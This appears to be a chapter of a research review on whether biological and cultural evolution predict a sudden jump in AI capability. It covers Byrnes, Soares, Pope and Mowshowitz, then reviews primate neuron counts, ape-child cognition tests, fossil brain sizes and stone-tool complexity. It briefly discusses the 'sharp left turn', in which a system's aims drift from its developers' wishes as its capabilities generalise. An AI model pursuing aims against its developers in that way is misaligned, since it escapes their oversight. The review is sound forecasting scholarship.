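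Three processes shaped what a modern person can do, and they run at very different speeds. Natural selection changes genes slightly each generation, while a brain learns from second to second within one lifetime. Through culture, people pass on part of what they learn. Culture becomes cumulative when people improve this shared knowledge over generations, until no individual could have invented it alone. People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they made stone tools. Genes therefore explain little of the difference between stone tools and nuclear weapons. A forecast about AI depends on which of the three processes AI training resembles.

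### Two ways to match the parts

People compare training with evolution because both have two layers, as Steven Byrnes explained in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). When a program learns to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm such as gradient descent edits an inner algorithm that turns the picture on the screen into moves. Evolution is also an outer process, and it edited the brain through the genome. Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, thinks this resemblance misleads people about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

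Byrnes argues that the comparison between evolution and AGI development fits only if three conditions hold: an automatic search finds the inner algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the resulting algorithm can work out new things by itself. Humans meet the last condition because a person can answer a hard question without further evolution. Byrnes expects AGI to meet at most two of these conditions, and he prefers to compare the genome with the code that engineers write.

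| In humans | If training corresponds to evolution | If the genome corresponds to code |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gradient descent | The engineers, perhaps helped by an automatic search over a few settings |
| Genome | The trained weights | The code for the learning algorithm |
| Learning within a lifetime | What the model works out while it runs | Training |
| An adult's thought and action | The model after it has worked something out | The trained model |

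The size of the genome is one reason to prefer the right-hand column. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the outer layer of the brain has more than 100 trillion connections. Nobody knows exactly how much information those connections store, but it is very probably far more than the genome could specify, so adults must have learned nearly everything they know. A language model's weights store what the model learned from its training text, so they are more like an adult's memory than a genome.

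Byrnes also doubts that engineers could copy evolution's method. If every candidate learner had to learn about the world from scratch, one trial might take weeks or months. A search that slow might yield only a few dozen bits of information about what works, which is enough to tune some settings but not to invent a way of learning. Programmers would instead look at each failure and fix the code themselves.

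Byrnes identified the weakest point in his argument as the possibility that training might produce a model that starts with a lot of knowledge and can then extend it indefinitely without any change to its weights. He thought this unlikely, partly because a model that already knows the answers gets little reward for learning how to find them. But he granted that GPT-3 could already work some things out within its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, so the middle column fits today's systems better than those of 2021.

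### The sharp left turn and Pope's objection

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that AI systems will at some point begin to work really well in domains far beyond their training, including domains that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He called this a "sharp left turn". He also expects the methods that kept a system's aims in line with its developers' wishes to fail at that point. Either this claim or the one about speed could be true without the other.

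The evolutionary argument for a sudden gain in AI ability compares training to evolution. Evolution built brains, which then acquired new abilities far faster than evolution could add them. If training similarly builds an inner learner, that learner may improve much faster than training could improve it, and the change would look abrupt to anyone following the training.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) accepts that humans went through such a change but argues that its cause was specific to evolution. The animals of one generation together take billions of small learning steps, but what they learned is lost when they die, and only a slight shift in the species' genes remains. Humans broke this pattern when they began to pass on a growing share of what they had learned.

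Pope estimates how much faster culture moves than genes. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn is passed on, culture moves roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes. This treats an adjustment in one brain as equal to a whole generation of selection, which nobody has measured, and the share passed on is a guess. But the conclusion holds even with large errors, since that share would have to fall to about one part in a billion before culture lost its advantage.

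On this account, brains could improve smoothly throughout, but the improvements made a large difference only once learning could accumulate across generations instead of being lost with each one. The human jump came from removing that bottleneck, so an AI developer could get a comparable jump only if there were a comparable bottleneck to remove.

Pope argues that developers have none. They put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result. To copy evolution, they would have to give an inner learner about a billion times as much computation as the outer process, leave it unsupervised, and delete it after each outer step. Researchers have tried two-level training on a much smaller scale. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer, and later work performed about as well with almost none of the inner computation.

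Developers usually train each new model from scratch, so they discard some earlier work. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used a ninth as much as the latest (a tenth, plus a hundredth, and so on). Reusing all that work perfectly would therefore add about 11% to the latest model's computation. If each model uses three times as much as its predecessor, it would add 50%. Either gain would be useful to a developer, but both are far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

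### Does the human case still count as evidence?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks Pope demands too close a match (*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, 2023). He argues that an inner learner only needs to be better than the process that built it at the things that matter, even without a billion times the computation. He also argues that if humans had gained abilities steadily and taken millions of years to build a civilisation, people would surely be less inclined to expect a jump in AI. The jump that did happen must therefore be a reason to expect one.

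In a comment on that reply, Pope put the disagreement in terms of probability. Soares's side assumes that the human jump would have been very unlikely unless minds are prone to such jumps. Pope thinks it was almost certain either way, because evolution wasted what animals learned. In Christiano's bound, this means that *p*, the chance of seeing a human jump even if intelligence doesn't by nature come in jumps, is close to 1.

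Mowshowitz is right that the human case is some evidence unless *p* is exactly 1. But at a *p* of 0.95 it can raise the odds by only about 5%. For it to be stronger evidence, he has to show that Pope is overconfident about *p*, and there is some reason to think so. Pope's mechanism explains why progress sped up once learning accumulated, but not why only one lineage reached that point in hundreds of millions of years, which a theory that makes the jump nearly certain should explain.

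Pope says the objection also leaves open other routes to a fast takeoff. AI systems might speed up AI research or look for new training data that gives them useful abilities. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human change because neither would suddenly release a process many orders of magnitude faster than everything before it.

Mowshowitz finds this distinction unconvincing for AI research. He thinks AI systems that improve the training of other AI systems are very much like humans who find better ways to teach other humans, which is the mechanism Pope credits with the human jump. Many copies of a system as good as a human researcher, each running faster than a human, could speed up the work by orders of magnitude. Automation might come one role at a time, but Mowshowitz thinks the whole process would still take only years, compared with centuries for industrial civilisation and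 millennia for farming.

Whether it does depends on how much of the research the systems can do, which AI companies have begun to measure, and on what delays the rest. The analogy with culture adds little to the answer, because forecasters need good figures on the automation of research and can't get them from human evolution.

### Generating ideas and judging them

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of training, but he still expects something like a sharp left turn. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he argues that Pope explains only how ideas pass from one mind to another, while progress also requires people to pick out the good ideas and build on them without limit. A language model takes in human ideas very well, so it passes Pope's test, but it could still lack the ability to select good ideas and keep building on them.

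His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, also improved without human games, because the rules of chess determine who has won. Proof-checking software can give an AI system similar certainty in mathematics. But people developed mathematics without such software, relying on a sense of which ideas were plausible and fitted together. They use the same sense in law, business and military strategy, where no program can check the answers.

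Pope had described how far a system can improve when the process scoring its outputs has limited accuracy. A model produces many outputs, a second process scores them, and developers train the model on the best ones, then repeat the cycle. This works for a long time in chess and formal proofs. In most domains, he argued, the scores eventually stop matching real quality and the model stops improving. If anyone had an easy and reliable way to tell which of two scientific theories or engineering designs was better, the world would already look very different.

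Byrnes replies that human judgement improves with practice, even where nobody can check the answers. For example, people who spend years on mathematics get better at telling which ideas are promising. He also rejects Pope's suggestion that the supply of new data would limit an AI system's progress, since some scientists have learned far more than others from the same amount of data. This is probably their most important disagreement, because the ceiling in Pope's cycle would keep rising if a system could improve its judgement as well as its outputs. Human scientists have improved their judgement, at least in a community that also runs experiments, but we can't tell from their example how to make a machine do the same.

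Byrnes's threshold is different from the automation of AI research. AI systems designing better AI systems would be like early humans breeding cleverer children. Early humans did not do this, and people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with roughly the same brains. Language models, by contrast, had improved up to January 2025 because people gave them more computation, better data and new training methods. Byrnes judged that month that no publicly available model could select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree. A person who notices that a belief makes no sense can drop it permanently, while a model that noticed this in one conversation would make the same mistake in the next.

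He guessed that the transition would probably be gradual, lasting longer than a single training run and perhaps taking a couple of years. That forecast is considerably milder than the phrase "sharp left turn" suggests, and much of it is compatible with what Pope allows.

Readers of Pope's essay later asked whether long chains of reasoning had made AI training resemble evolution after all. A model may now write a long train of thought before training gives it a single reward, much as an animal lives a whole life before selection acts on how many offspring it had. One reader answered that training can adjust a model according to what it wrote along the way, whereas evolution can't copy an animal's experiences into its offspring. The model also keeps its weights from one problem to the next. Even a chain of a million tokens would have only about a thousandth as many steps as Pope counts in one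 human generation.

### How long a copied skill lasts

Pope's bottleneck is a matter of degree, because a species can pass on skills and still lose them quickly. In a simple mathematical model published in 2012, the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland found that slightly more accurate copying could be enough to start cumulative culture, and that the rate of entirely new inventions mattered little.

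Small gains in copying accuracy can make a skill last much longer. Suppose one learner in each generation copies a skill from one teacher. Halving the error rate then doubles the number of transmissions the skill lasts on average. If copying succeeds 90% of the time, one attempt in ten fails and the skill lasts about 10 transmissions. At 95% it lasts about 20, and at 99% about 100.

Now suppose that the group also invents one new skill per generation. At 90% accuracy, its stock grows until it holds 10 skills, because it then loses one per generation and gains one. At 95%, the stock levels off at 20. Each generation benefits from this culture, but the benefit stops growing, so animals could have traditions for millions of years without continuing to accumulate skills.

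The stock of skills can grow without limit if old skills help people to invent new ones. If each skill adds 0.07 of a new skill per generation, a group that copies with 90% accuracy loses 10% of its skills per generation and gains only 7% from existing ones, so the stock levels off at about 33. At 95% accuracy, the group loses 5% and gains 7%, so the stock keeps growing by about 2% per generation. A small improvement in copying is enough to remove the limit, even though nobody has become more intelligent.

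Having more learners also helps a skill survive. If two people independently try to copy a skill, each with a 90% chance of success, both fail only 1% of the time, so the skill lasts as long as it would with one learner who succeeds 99% of the time. This may partly explain why progress sped up again after people took up farming and lived closer together, long after they had acquired language.

A computer can copy a model's weights exactly, so once one copy has a skill, a thousand copies can have it within minutes. No human teacher can pass on a skill so quickly or accurately. But copying passes on only what is already in the weights, including mistakes. To teach the model something new, a developer has to change the weights, which can damage what the model learned before. Erden and Faltings (2025) explain in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* that a network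 trained on a new task optimises for that task alone, with nothing to protect its performance on the old one. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but the number of examples needed grows with everything the system has to remember.

### Agents that keep what they learn

The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that humans outdo chimpanzees mainly because they are much better at learning from one another, and only secondarily because they reason better alone. If it is right, the jump in human ability required both a talent for learning from others and a stock of knowledge worth learning, and each was of little use without the other. Ngo had also raised this problem, and Byrnes pointed out in 2021 that AI developers, unlike early humans, don't face it. From the start of training, language models have an enormous written culture to learn from and are rewarded for using it.

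This is a good reason to think AI has already had much of the benefit that culture gave to humans. It also fits the changing selection pressures argument. A new model that learns slightly better than its predecessor contributes to an existing civilisation rather than starting a second one.

But learning from a culture and adding to it are different abilities. When a deployed model works out how to repair a difficult piece of software, what it learned is usually lost when the task ends unless someone saves it. This resembles the loss that Pope describes in animals, so AI may have a bottleneck of its own. If many agents kept what they learned, checked it and passed it to one another, they would have a culture that grew without people writing it down for them.

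Pope's own way of counting suggests that the first effect would be much smaller for AI than it was for humans. Suppose a company uses as much computation to run its models as to train them. Even if all the computation used to run them produced lasting knowledge, the computation that went into learning would only double. In humans, nearly all learning had taken place within individual lifetimes and was being lost at death, so there was far more to recover.

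A doubling could still matter a great deal if the gains compounded. The agents' stock of knowledge might grow like that of the group that copies at 95%, with each lesson making the next one easier to find. This depends on how reliably the agents can tell good lessons from bad ones, which is Byrnes's point about selection. Agents that shared everything without checking it would fill their common store with errors. Shared learning could therefore plausibly be a new threshold, but we can't estimate from the human precedent how large it would be or when it would come.

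### The same equation at different speeds

Some researchers hope to make progress by showing that selection and learning are mathematically the same. They are in one respect, because selection changes a genetic variant's share of a population by the same formula that Bayes's rule uses to revise the probability of a hypothesis. If a variant has share *p* and fitness *w*, and the average fitness is *W*, its share after selection is *p* × *w* / *W*. In Bayes's rule, *p* is the initial probability of the hypothesis, *w* is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, and *W* is the overall probability of the observation. A variant that starts at 50% with a fitness of 1.2, against a rival's 1.0, rises to about 54.5%. So does a hypothesis that starts at 50% if the observation has a 60% chance under it and a 50% chance under its rival.

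Gradient descent also has a counterpart in evolution. In a standard equation of quantitative genetics, which holds under simplifying assumptions, a population's average for a trait moves in the direction that raises fitness. The size of the change is how steeply fitness changes with the trait, multiplied by the trait's heritable variation. In gradient descent, the learning rate, which the developer sets, takes the place of heritable variation.

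Erden and Faltings draw a looser parallel, describing a network's random starting weights as a pool of variation from which gradient descent strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the others. They say the parallel breaks down because evolution keeps adding new variation to what it has already built, while ordinary training works through its initial supply once.

None of this shows how fast AI will advance. The equations give the change per step, and a step can be a human generation of 20 years or a training update that takes seconds. They use the slope at the present position, so they can't predict whether the slope further on will be flat or steep. The effect of a step also depends on the structure of what is being changed. Erden and Faltings describe a fruit fly experiment in which changing the control of eye development produced fairly complete eye-like structures on the wings. The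 same equation would describe selection on a change that large and on a slightly longer bristle.

A more basic limit of the equation for genetic variants is that it leaves out the knowledge people accumulate through culture. The equation applied to human ancestors before they had cumulative culture, and it still applies to humans now, but nobody could have used it to predict the rise of technology, which depended on that knowledge.

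## Evidence from living animals, fossils and stone tools

The chimpanzee comparison depends on claims about biology that the people debating it mostly took on trust. Yudkowsky's argument requires that the human brain is a modest revision of an ape's. Christiano's requires that selection on apes largely ignored culture and technology. Both accept that the human rise was sudden. Studies of living animals, fossil skulls and stone tools bear on all three claims, and their findings depend a good deal on what the researchers chose to count.

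### A larger primate brain

Brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons, because different groups of mammals pack them at different densities. The neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent invented a counting method that made species easier to compare. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a review, summarises the subsequent findings that primates fit more neurons into a given volume and that, by neuron count, the human brain is a primate brain scaled up in proportion.

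*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, from Herculano-Houzel's group, describes the human brain as ordinary except for its total number of neurons. Its mass and the volume of its cortex, the folded outer layer, are what we would expect in a primate brain with that many neurons. Some other primates even have a larger share of their neurons in the cortex.

The human brain has at least 87 billion neurons, compared with 6.4 billion in a macaque's, according to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. Gorillas and orangutans have about a third as many as humans, or roughly 29 billion. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, so if the number of neurons increases in proportion to brain size, chimpanzees should have about as many as gorillas and orangutans.

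One form of the argument from chimpanzees holds that the brain quadrupled from macaque to chimpanzee and quadrupled again from chimpanzee to human, yet only the second quadrupling led to civilisation. By these figures, the number of neurons rises about 4.5 times from macaque to great ape and about 3 times from great ape to human. This correction strengthens Yudkowsky's case, since the smaller multiple had the larger consequences. But nobody knows whether ability depends on the multiple or on the number of neurons added. The step from ape to human adds about 58 billion neurons and the step from macaque to ape about 23 billion, so by addition the human step is about two and a half times as large.

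The total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. However, 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, perhaps because of the elephant's special needs in sensing and movement. That leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex alone.

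Even the number of cortical neurons is only loosely related to ability. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies in which adults' counts differed by a factor of two or more, and in one study they ranged from 10 to 25 billion. Some of that spread may be counting error, but two people whose counts differ twofold are clearly nowhere near as different in ability as a person and an ape.

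The growth may have required only small genetic changes. Researchers who grew small pieces of brain tissue from human and chimpanzee cells found that one phase in the division of neuron-producing cells lasts 17.5 hours in humans and 12.8 in chimpanzees. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* proposes that small changes in gene regulation may have contributed to the human brain's size by prolonging growth before birth. This is good support for Yudkowsky's premise if "modest" describes the instructions for building a brain, but the result, three times as many neurons, is not modest.

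### Children and apes on the same tests

A larger brain might make an animal better at everything, or it might mainly serve a particular skill. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these possibilities in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries and care centres, and to 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. None had seen the tests before, and each participant spent three to five hours on them over several days.

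The physical tasks tested understanding of space, quantity and cause, for instance by having participants track a hidden reward. The social tasks tested learning by watching, communication and theory of mind, which here meant following another individual's gaze and working out what it was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin in both sets of tasks.

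| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children did as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored twice as high on the social ones. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that a later analysis of the correlations between scores found no sign of a single general ability behind them. They conclude that humans don't differ from apes simply by having more general intelligence.

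These averages combine very different results on individual tasks. Social learning accounts for about two thirds of the children's lead in the social half, yet each participant had only three trials of it. Without those trials, the children's lead over chimpanzees would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. The children and chimpanzees tied on causality because large differences cancelled out. Only 23% of the children fetched a reward with a stick, compared with 74% of the chimpanzees, but the children did better on the other three causality tasks, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was.

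Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that these three results could also mean that humans are distinctive in how they understand unseen causes in general, of which other people's intentions are one kind. That would be closer to the broad, transferable ability Yudkowsky has in mind than to a specialised talent for culture.

Humans also designed and ran the tests, but the team found no sign that apes that were wary of strangers and new objects did worse on the social tasks. Age is a harder problem, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. The study shows that humans pull ahead in social learning early, before school or writing can have helped them, but it can't rule out that a larger brain gives adults a general advantage.

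Still, the result fits Christiano and Pope's account better than an explanation based on brainpower alone. At an age when children reason about objects roughly as well as chimpanzees, they are already far better at learning from others, as we would expect if selection had begun to favor culture.

### Accumulation in other animals

Many species have traditions that individuals learn from one another, as *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* notes. Humans are usually said to be unique only in having culture that accumulates. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes a review that judged the evidence for accumulation inconclusive in chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, macaques and crows. The paper also questions some of the evidence that human technology has become more complex. A count of outstanding scientific contributions shows that their number grew,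 and a history of steam engines shows that inventors built on earlier engines, but neither measures complexity.

Recent work has narrowed the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave a puzzle box to two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in all. None solved it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the solution. Chimpanzees can therefore learn a skill from others that they fail to invent, which is one ingredient of cumulative culture. However, the solution came from people, so the experiment doesn't show chimpanzees building on their own inventions.

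In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman (2024) argue that other animals' cultures also build up over generations but run into limits, and that human culture is special because it can keep expanding into new possibilities. On this view, humans differ from apes in having escaped those limits, much as a small gain in copying accuracy can let a stock of skills grow indefinitely.

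Shah asks whether a monkey with a little early culture would have more children. Chimpanzees use tools to get food and learn some of these techniques from one another, so a little culture probably does help them reproduce. If so, selection favoured culture to some extent in apes, and something other than a complete lack of selection must have stopped culture from accumulating. This is compatible with Christiano's argument, since he claimed only that selection in chimpanzees doesn't primarily favour culture. But it makes it more plausible that the obstacle was in how their minds work.

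### Breeding for bigger brains

Breeding experiments let researchers change which traits are selected and observe the effects, which comparisons of living species can't show because the changes happened long ago. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (2013), Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selectively bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed in brain size by about 9%. Large-brained females did better on a test of numerical learning.

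The drawbacks appeared just as fast. Large-brained males had guts about 20% smaller than small-brained males did, and large-brained females had guts about 8% smaller than small-brained females did. The large-brained fish also produced 19% fewer offspring in their first brood. In the wild, selection would favour the bigger brain only if it made up for those lost offspring.

The experiment supports half of Christiano's reply. A trait whose benefits and drawbacks had been in balance changed as soon as researchers began to select for it. The fish had somewhat larger brains and scored better on one learning test, but they showed no leap to a new range of skills.

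The breeding experiment also gives a rate to compare with the growth of human brains. If both sets of lines contributed equally to the 9% difference, brain size changed by about 2% per generation. Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size in three million years, which is about 0.0007% per 20-year generation, or some 3,000 times slower. The comparison is rough, because breeders would run out of useful variation if they kept up the faster pace for long. Even so, it suggests that for most of those three million years, the benefits of a slightly larger brain barely outweighed its drawbacks for the individual.

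Dogs are a less controlled example of a change in what is selected for. People have in a sense selected them to live in human company, and Herrmann and colleagues point out that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. This selection seems to have altered a particular set of skills without raising intelligence overall.

The trade-off in guppies resembles one that biologists have proposed for humans. Under the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Klotz summarises, human ancestors could evolve larger brains because a richer diet let them manage with smaller guts. He also cites evidence that birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates in the wild, but that large-brained mammals have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters, which puts their species at greater risk of extinction.

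*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that the energy available to great apes limits their number of neurons, and that human ancestors overcame this limit. If this is right, better food explains much of the increase in intelligence that Yudkowsky attributes to better wiring.

### What the skulls show

Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. The earliest had brains of around 350 millilitres, while the *Homo sapiens* average peaked at 1,499 millilitres in the late Stone Age, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives about 450 millilitres for *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, some three million years ago. Hominin brains therefore grew by less than a third in the first four million years and then roughly tripled in the next three.

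Palaeontologists disagree about whether this growth was gradual. One influential view, punctuated equilibrium, is that species change little for long periods and then change quickly, typically when a new species forms. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) tested this view on 285 skulls. Average brain size can rise because brains get larger within each species over time, or because larger-brained species replace smaller-brained ones. The team's model estimated these two effects separately and allowed for body mass and for how closely the species were related. The team ran the model on 1,000 versions of the data to account for uncertain dates, classifications and family trees.

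Brains grew over time within hominin species. After accounting for this growth and for body mass, Püschel and colleagues found no separate trend between species over time, and the number of times a lineage had split didn't predict relative brain size. Growth within species was slow in *Australopithecus*, faster in later species such as *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. They conclude that ordinary change within populations can explain the whole increase in relative brain size.

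Püschel's team had no matching estimate of body mass for 184 of the 285 skulls, so it drew a plausible value for each from other members of the species. The main results held up when the team changed its assumptions, including the method for filling these gaps. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, however, finds repeated periods without growth in brain volume, both within regions and across the Old World. Some of the disagreement may come from the measure, because Püschel's team studied brain size relative to body mass.

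Another team found evidence for acceleration too. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, compared four models of how hominin brains grew relative to bodies. They scored each model on how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for complexity; lower scores are better. The model with both an upward trend and acceleration did best. It beat steady growth by about 6 points and undirected drift by about 9, both substantial margins. It beat acceleration without a trend by only 1.5 points, which is too little to mean much.

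Brain growth accelerated, but it was still gradual. The tripling over three million years took about 150,000 generations, and no parents would have noticed that their children had larger brains. The change looks sudden only in comparison with the hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution before it.

Not every hominin followed the trend towards larger brains. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 430 millilitres and made sophisticated tools. *Homo naledi*, in southern Africa, had a brain of between 465 and 610 millilitres and lived at the same time as Neanderthals. *Homo sapiens* brains have also shrunk somewhat since their peak, over a period in which people invented farming, writing and industry.

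### What the tools show

Stone tools are closer to a record of what their makers knew. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) analysed how many steps it took to make each kind of tool. To find out how far toolmakers could get without cumulative culture, they looked at tools used by other primates, tools made by inexperienced modern toolmakers, and stones flaked at random.

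Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that toolmaking from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago stayed within the one-to-six-step range of these comparison cases. It took four to seven steps from 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 after that. The upper limit rose by one step between the first two periods and by 11 between the last two. The lower limit rose by only one step between the last two, so simple methods survived alongside the elaborate ones.

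Paige and Perreault take this as a sign that cumulative culture began about 600,000 years ago, perhaps before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence of cumulative culture to between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. It relies on experiments in which modern people found many of the tools from that time difficult or impossible to learn to make alone or just by watching.

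This is the most abrupt change in the physical evidence, but some of it may come from the way archaeologists find and count tools. Younger sites are usually easier to find, and a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually complex technique. Wood, hide and plant fibre rarely survive, as *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* emphasises, so most early technology may have left no trace. Chimpanzees and other living primates make most of their tools from such materials. *Searching for the earliest archaeological record* says the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably used tools, though physical evidence from before 3.4 million years ago is scarce.

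Other measures of complexity show a gentler rise. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* counted the levels of sub-task that a toolmaker must organise within the main task. It found four in Oldowan, the simplest early method of striking flakes, and six in the later Acheulean method, in which the toolmaker first prepares the surface to strike. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* similarly analysed how chimpanzees pound with tools. The chimpanzees' sequences had less depth than human toolmaking, but did not differ from Oldowan toolmaking on two statistical measures of how varied and uneven the structure was.

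*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) also spreads the main inventions over a long period. People were making bone tools systematically by 1.5 million years ago and preparing stone cores in a planned sequence from about 900,000 years ago. Barbed bone points appear by 800,000 years ago, convincing signs of fire by 780,000, and wooden structures and spears by at least 400,000. Given these dates, the change around 600,000 years ago looks like part of a long acceleration.

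Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make stone tools. This counts against loss of that knowledge as an explanation for the slow start. Either hominins copied one another well enough to preserve simple skills but not to build on them, or the skills were so simple that individuals kept reinventing them. The second possibility is plausible because inexperienced people today can make tools of similar complexity.

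The evidence therefore dates three changes to different times. Brain growth sped up after three million years ago, the gap between the most elaborate stone tools and the rest widened after 600,000 years ago, and technology as a whole began to advance rapidly within the last 10,000 years. Treating the change from chimpanzee to human as a single step combines all three, which makes it look more abrupt than any of them was for most of the period.

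### Why primate brains grew

Whether selection came to favor different abilities depends on which abilities it favored before. Many biologists think it favored social skills, because an animal in a large group has to keep track of allies and rivals. Herrmann and colleagues cite studies in which primates that live in larger groups, or have more grooming partners, had a relatively larger neocortex, but they add that such correlations don't show which mental skills the extra tissue provides. Other biologists think selection favored skill at getting food. Fruit ripens in different places at different times, and nuts and insects are hard to extract, so an animal with a better memory or better tools eats better.

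For humans, a third explanation is culture. Once a group has useful skills, its best learners gain the most from them and have more children. The next generation therefore learns better, and the group can maintain more skills. Key describes a similar feedback between tools and bodies. Cutting and cooking food made it easier to chew, which allowed teeth and jaws to shrink, and people with small jaws then depended more on tools and fire.

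Culture probably can't be the whole explanation, because *Homo erectus* already had a much larger brain about two million years ago, when stone tools were still no more complex than those that inexperienced people can make today. Diet or social life would have to explain that early growth, unless there was a complex culture whose objects have since decayed. Culture is a better explanation for the later growth. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, brains grew mainly along with bodies at first and more independently of them in the last 500,000 years, roughly when toolmaking became more elaborate.

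These explanations can also work together. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* proposes that an increasingly variable climate began to favor learning from others when hominins already had large societies and hands free to make tools. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes several cycles that reinforced one another, including one in the brain's energy supply. We would expect such feedback to produce the accelerating growth that Püschel and colleagues found, but they can't tell whether social life, culture, technology or language drove it.

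Feedback between culture and learning would change Christiano's account somewhat. The target of selection would have shifted gradually rather than switching at some point in prehistory, because each improvement in culture raised the value of the next improvement in learning. Brain size would then have followed a curve that steepens without a break, which roughly matches the fossil skulls.

### Does intelligence pay?

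Klotz also uses mass extinctions as natural experiments to support his doubts about the long-run value of general intelligence. When an asteroid killed about 76% of species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, or to live in burrows or water. Researchers who study that extinction don't list intelligence among the factors that helped. Mammals' brains grew afterwards, as mammals spread into habitats the dinosaurs had left empty.

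He concedes that his comparison of humans with horseshoe crabs and other ancient lineages suffers from survivorship bias, because it leaves out the simple lineages that died out, which would lower the average. The record of extinctions also provides little evidence about whether cleverer apes had more young, which is a more basic problem for the takeoff debate.

In a discussion below *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015), an essay for AI Impacts, a reader suggested that general intelligence may not be useful to an animal until it is nearly human. Katja Grace replied that such a trait should be almost all or nothing, like flight, whereas animals seem to range across a spectrum of intelligence. She presented this tentatively, but it is a good argument, because animals of intermediate intelligence must have benefited from the energy their brains use. It is less persuasive for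 open-ended culture, which does look much closer to all or nothing among living animals.

### The limits of a single lineage

The premise that Christiano relies on most has the least direct evidence, because none of these studies measured whether apes that learn better from others leave more offspring. Field researchers could in principle find out by following wild chimpanzees over several generations. Neuron counts give better support to Yudkowsky's premise that the change in design was small, but they can't separate the effect of a larger brain from the effect of what people taught one another once they had it.

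More fossils wouldn't fully solve this problem. Neanderthals, *Homo erectus* and modern humans are not independent trials, since they inherited much of their anatomy and probably many of their habits from the same ancestors. Püschel and colleagues modelled how far shared ancestry explains differences in brain size, and their measure came out at about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. Over a few million years, this one branch acquired free hands, richer food, larger brains and better tools, while the climate became more variable. If elephants or ravens had also developed open-ended culture, researchers could see which of these changes those animals had done without.

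The same problem affects *p* in Christiano's bound, the chance that a changed target alone would produce a jump like the human one. The direct way to estimate *p* would be to find many lineages in which selection had begun to favour culture and count how many then made such a jump. Only one such lineage is known, and it is our own.

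## Estimates drawn from how much work evolution did

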